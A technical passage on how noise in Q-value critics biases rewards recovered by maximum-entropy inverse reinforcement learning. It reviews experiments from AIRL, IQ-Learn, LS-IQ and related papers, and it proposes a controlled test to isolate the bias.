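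A penalty for uncertainty could in principle cancel b(s), but penalties often scale with the standard deviation of the error, so they shrink more slowly than b(s) as data accumulate, as does the downward shift from clipping. If the penalty is one standard deviation, two actions tie, α = 1, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.2, then the penalty is 0.2 and the upward bias is 0.01, so the inferred reward is 0.19 too high. With 100 times as much data, the penalty falls to 0.02 and the bias to 0.0001. This penalty exceeds the bias at every noise level, because the bias for two tied actions is never more than 0.564 standard deviations.

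The raised reward does no harm as long as the same planner uses it with the same penalty. If the delivery company later sends more vans through the poorly known junction, the penalty there shrinks but the raised reward stays, so the planner routes drivers through the junction more often than they would choose.

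## What experiments on recovered rewards show

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of this bias on a recovered reward. Such an experiment would need a known true reward, a planner whose noise the experimenter controls, and a measure of the reward error in each state. Several experiments published between 2017 and 2023, and a theorem from 2024, come close in some respects. When researchers in these studies found a serious error in the reward or the learner's behaviour, they attributed it to something other than noise in the critic.

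### Experiments with exact planning

If the planner solves the soft Bellman equations exactly, b(s) is zero and any error in the recovered reward has another cause. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran such a test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using soft value iteration as the planner. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's and recovers the reward from it. The test environments had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere.

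In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a recovered reward that depended only on the state matched the true one up to a constant. A reward that could also depend on the action converged to a shaped version of Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] for Q(s,a) shows that this difference is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V. The shaping, rather than noise, causes large errors when the state-action reward is compared with the true one, but the reward still explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the original environment. When the transition probabilities were changed, the state-only reward still produced an optimal policy, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions.

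A planner can also make serious errors without any noise. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) presents an exact algorithm for the original maximum-entropy model and compares it with the algorithms that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010, which only approximate the learner's expected visits. The test used FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice, with 50 demonstrations and 50 repeats. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

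| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

Snoswell and colleagues compute the inverse learning error by finding the best policy for the recovered reward and adding up, over all states, how far its value under the true reward falls below that of the best possible policy. The 2008 algorithm's error hardly varied across the repeats, which suggests that it came from a faulty formula rather than random noise.

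They demonstrate the fault with an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The older algorithms predict uniform state visits whatever the reward is. This would be correct for maximum causal entropy IRL, which leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, but the original maximum-entropy model makes rewarding trajectories more likely even when the choice of action has no effect on which states follow. The exact algorithm therefore solves the original model exactly, including its log-expectation backup, log E[exp(V(s'))], and its optimism about transitions.

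This optimism may explain why the exact algorithm's error fell to zero when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful FrozenLake demonstrations. The best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. Successful episodes are the ones in which the random slips on the ice turned out well, so they fit a model that assumes favourable transitions.

The comparison shows that errors in the learner's expected visits can ruin a recovered reward on their own. This supports one step in the argument about b(s), which affects the reward through those same visits. The comparison provides no evidence about noisy Q-values.

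*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to comparing exact and noisy planning. On a small grid, a tabular version of the method recovered rewards very similar to those from classical maximum-entropy IRL. Another version, which used sampled Q-learning and a small neural network, recovered a grid reward from 30 demonstrations. Running both versions on the same grid and subtracting their rewards state by state would come close to measuring the effect of a noisy critic. The paper shows its grid rewards as maps and does not report these differences.

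### What the usual measures can detect

Inverse learning error can be 0 even when the bias has distorted the recovered reward. In the Left/Right example, all true rewards are 0, so every policy has the same true value. The inverse learning error is therefore 0 for any recovered reward, including one that is 0.217 too low for Right. More generally, the measure does not change with any reward error that leaves the best action unchanged in every state.

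The reported correlations between recovered and true rewards have a different weakness, which is that they compare the total rewards of whole episodes and so don't measure accuracy at each step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Garg and colleagues used ten demonstrations and found a correlation of 0.99 for their method, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL.

One advantage of episode totals is that most of the shaping cancels, because each step's shaping term adds the potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. But errors in rare states are hard to detect from totals. Suppose the true totals have a standard deviation of 1,000 across episodes, and one episode in 20 passes once through a state whose recovered reward is wrong by 10. If those visits are unrelated to the true total, the error adds a standard deviation of only 2.2, and the correlation between recovered and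 true totals stays above 0.99999. The reward in that state would have to be wrong by about 650 to lower the correlation to 0.99.

A high correlation can also occur despite a constant penalty at every step. If the true reward is 1 per step and the recovered reward is 0.8, every recovered total is 80% of the true one and the correlation is exactly 1. Yet a constant penalty changes behaviour when episodes differ in length. In Hopper, the total depends heavily on how long the robot stays upright, so even totals from a constant positive reward would probably correlate well with the true totals.

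Garg and colleagues report lower correlations on some other tasks, including 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Pong, their method takes the log-sum-exp of a neural network's estimates at a temperature of about 0.0001, which is nearly a hard maximum, so noise in the estimates could produce a relatively large bias. However, the network also had to learn from images, and the method penalizes large rewards. Any of these could have lowered the correlation, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

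Recovered rewards are harder to evaluate on real demonstrations, because nobody knows the true reward. Snoswell and colleagues also fitted rewards to taxi trips in Porto, on a road network of 292,604 segments, and had to score the predicted routes instead of the rewards. Their exact algorithm did best, while the 2008 algorithm did worse than predicting the shortest route. A reward that penalizes rarely driven streets could still predict most routes well, since most routes avoid those streets.

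Experiments also need enough runs to distinguish the bias from variation between runs. When the critic's errors in the Left/Right example stay fixed during training, the recovered state-only reward on the right averages −0.217, with a standard deviation of 0.74 across runs. Fu and colleagues averaged their transfer results over five runs. In this example, a five-run average would have a standard error of 0.33, which is larger than the bias. Reducing the standard error to half the bias would take about 46 runs. An experiment with many such states would need fewer runs, but only if it measured the reward error in each one.

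### Errors that resemble this bias

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo et al., 2023) describes a "reward bias" in IQ-Learn that is easy to mistake for the effect of b(s). It comes from IQ-Learn's assumption that absorbing states, which end an episode (when a robot falls over, for example), have a value of 0. The paper shows that, with the penalty on squared rewards that IQ-Learn uses in practice, training the critic amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with one fixed reward for the demonstrator's data and a lower one for the learner's. If these rewards are +1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, an absorbing state that the learner reaches should have a value of −1/(1 − γ) = −100, so a value of 0 is 100 too high.

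As with b(s), the critic overvalues states the demonstrator avoids, and the learner visits them too often. But this error comes from a convention about how episodes end, so more data or exact backups would not reduce it.

Their experiments fit that explanation. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal without entering an area that ended the episode, and the demonstrator never entered that area. The IQ-Learn agent did not reach the goal consistently, but it succeeded once the absorbing states had the correct value. One version of IQ-Learn also did worse on Walker, Hopper and a simulated Atlas robot, where episodes often end early, than on Ant and Half-Cheetah, where they almost always run to full length. Hopper is also the task with the correlation of 0.99, so a high correlation may not rule out serious errors in the states that end an episode.

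Al-Hafez and colleagues also clip the critic's targets to the range of possible values, which is −100 to 100 in this example. This stops Q-values from exploding but does little about b(s), because clipping doesn't change an overestimate of 0.2 in the middle of the range. At the top of the range, clipping creates a downward bias. If the true value is 100 and the errors are ±1, the clipped estimates are 100 and 99, which average 99.5.

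One paper found twin critics unnecessary in its implementation. This is weak evidence about overestimation in maximum-entropy IRL, because the paper's critic backs up an average of Q-values under the current policy, and independent noise cancels in that average.

Their analysis also provides a warning about maps of recovered rewards. Let d_E and d_L be the shares of time that the demonstrator and the learner spend on a state and action, and let c be the weight of the penalty on squared rewards. The optimal reward is

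r*(s,a) = (1/c) × (d_E − d_L) / (d_E + d_L)

An action that the learner sometimes takes but the demonstrator never takes has a reward of −1/c, however rarely the learner takes it. A map of this reward would show low values everywhere off the demonstrated path, even with perfect planning. A single noisy critic also lowers rewards where there is little data, so a map with high rewards only in demonstrated states is not enough to conclude that noise lowered the rewards elsewhere.

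Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify another cause. They replaced AIRL's original policy optimizer with soft actor-critic. The learner imitated the demonstrator better, but they argue that the recovered reward became less suitable for new environments. They blame soft actor-critic's entropy term. If the demonstrator maximizes reward without an entropy bonus and the learner has one, their theorem implies that the recovered state-only reward is

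r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) − γα E[entropy of the demonstrator's policy in s']

where f is some function of the state. The last term cancels the learner's entropy bonus. If the next state has ten equally likely actions and α = 1, the term lowers the reward by about 2.3γ. Because it depends on where actions lead, it can mislead a planner once the transitions change.

The term comes from a mismatch between the demonstrator and the model, not from noise, so exact planning would not remove it. It disappears if the demonstrator is a soft planner. With finitely many actions, it is also zero wherever the demonstrator always chooses the same action.

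A difference in how well the rewards transfer could still have several causes. Zhang and colleagues recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes ordinary reward, and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy. Switching to PPO removes the entropy term, but it also removes the Q-value critics. Soft actor-critic usually takes the smaller of two critics' estimates, which can make b(s) negative, so some of any improvement could come from removing this negative b(s). Experimenters could separate the two effects by varying α. For given behaviour, the entropy term is proportional to α, whereas the downward shift from taking the smaller estimate does not depend on α directly.

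### A test that would isolate the bias

Fu and colleagues' random environments already have a known reward and an exact solution. An experimenter could add controlled noise as follows:

1. Draw an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward. Compute the soft policy exactly for a known α, and use its exact expected visits in place of sampled demonstrations.
2. Assign each state a number n at random, to stand for the critic's visits to each action there. It should be unrelated to the state's reward and to the demonstrator's visits.
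3. Plan with soft backups, adding fresh normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2/√n to the next state's Q-values before every backup. Compute the learner's policy from the average Q-values, so that noise in the policy does not distort the rewards of rare actions.
4. Fit a state-only reward until the learner matches the demonstrator. Do this once without noise and once with each of five backups: a single critic, the mean of two critics, the double estimator, clipped twin critics, and the average of the single and double estimators.
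5. Subtract the average error from each recovered reward, and regress what remains on n.

Subtracting the average removes shaping only if a state-only reward is determined up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this using the rank of the transition matrix P under the optimal policy. Their condition averages over actions, which discards the equations that restrict f. For γ < 1, γP − I is always invertible, so after averaging, every change in the reward corresponds to some f.

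A safer check treats each action separately. A shaping term is state-only if the expected value of f in the next state is the same for all four actions. This gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknowns. Constant functions always satisfy these equations and, with randomly drawn transitions, are almost always the only solutions.

A bias of b(s) changes a state-only reward by −b(s), so the biases of the five backups determine the predicted errors. The table lists them, before subtracting the average, for a state with two equally good actions and two much worse ones, where α = 1 and the critics are independent with n visits each.

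| Backup | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic | −0.21 | −0.059 | −0.0025 |
| Mean of two critics | −0.11 | −0.030 | −0.0012 |
| Average of single and double estimators | −0.028 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Double estimator | +0.15 | +0.053 | +0.0025 |
| Clipped twin critics | +0.41 | +0.24 | +0.055 |

With a single critic, the recovered reward is lowest relative to the true reward where visits are few, so the regression slope is positive. The slope is negative with clipped critics.

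When the noise is small, the error is about −1/n with a single critic, +1/n with the double estimator, and 1.13/√n − 0.68/n with clipped critics. A regression on both 1/n and 1/√n should therefore give a coefficient on 1/√n that is near zero for the first two and clearly positive for clipped critics. Halving the standard deviation of all the noise should cut the single critic's errors to about a quarter and the clipped critics' errors to about half. Without noise, every slope should be zero.

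Repeating the experiment with neural critics would show whether the effect persists when errors are correlated across states and actions. The experimenter could delete 90% of the critic's training transitions from randomly chosen regions, leave the demonstrations unchanged, and compare the rewards recovered with and without the deletion. Each comparison would require retraining the critic many times.

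### Separating noise from a wrong model

Demonstrators avoid bad states, so in ordinary data the states with low visit counts often have low rewards. In such data, many modelling errors produce the same pattern as noise, so the visit counts have to be random.

Suppose planning is exact, but the analyst assumes a temperature of 2 when the driver's true temperature is 1. Behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the temperature, so the recovered reward is twice the true one. An industrial estate with a true reward of −10 is assigned −20, and a main road with a true reward of −1 is assigned −2. If the data contain few visits to the estate, the reward is most underestimated where visits are rarest, as with a single noisy critic. If the analyst instead assumed a temperature of 0.5, the recovered rewards would be −5 and −0.5, and the errors would resemble those from clipping.

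When counts are assigned randomly, the error from a wrong temperature is unrelated to n on average. This error also appears in the fit without noise, so subtracting that fit from the noisy one leaves the part caused by noise. The same subtraction removes errors from a reward that wrongly excludes actions, a demonstrator who is optimistic about transitions, or an entropy bonus that the demonstrator does not have.

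A slope of zero is evidence against the bias only if the reward can vary freely between states. In the two-village example, the shared weight changed the reward by the same amount in both villages, so a regression would give a slope of zero even though noise caused the whole error. The comparison with the noise-free fit would still detect that error.

An analyst with real data cannot run the planner without noise, but can estimate the noise-free reward by training critics on different amounts of data. Let r_n be the average reward recovered by critics trained on n samples and r_2n the average for critics trained on twice as many, with the same demonstrations and the same rule for removing shaping. If the single critic's error is proportional to 1/n, then 2r_2n − r_n estimates the reward without noise. For clipped critics, whose error is mostly proportional to 1/√n, the estimate is (√2 r_2n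 − r_n)/(√2 − 1). Both estimates require errors that are small compared with α and shrink at the expected rate, so they would not remove errors caused by a network's limited capacity or by an incorrect model of the demonstrator.
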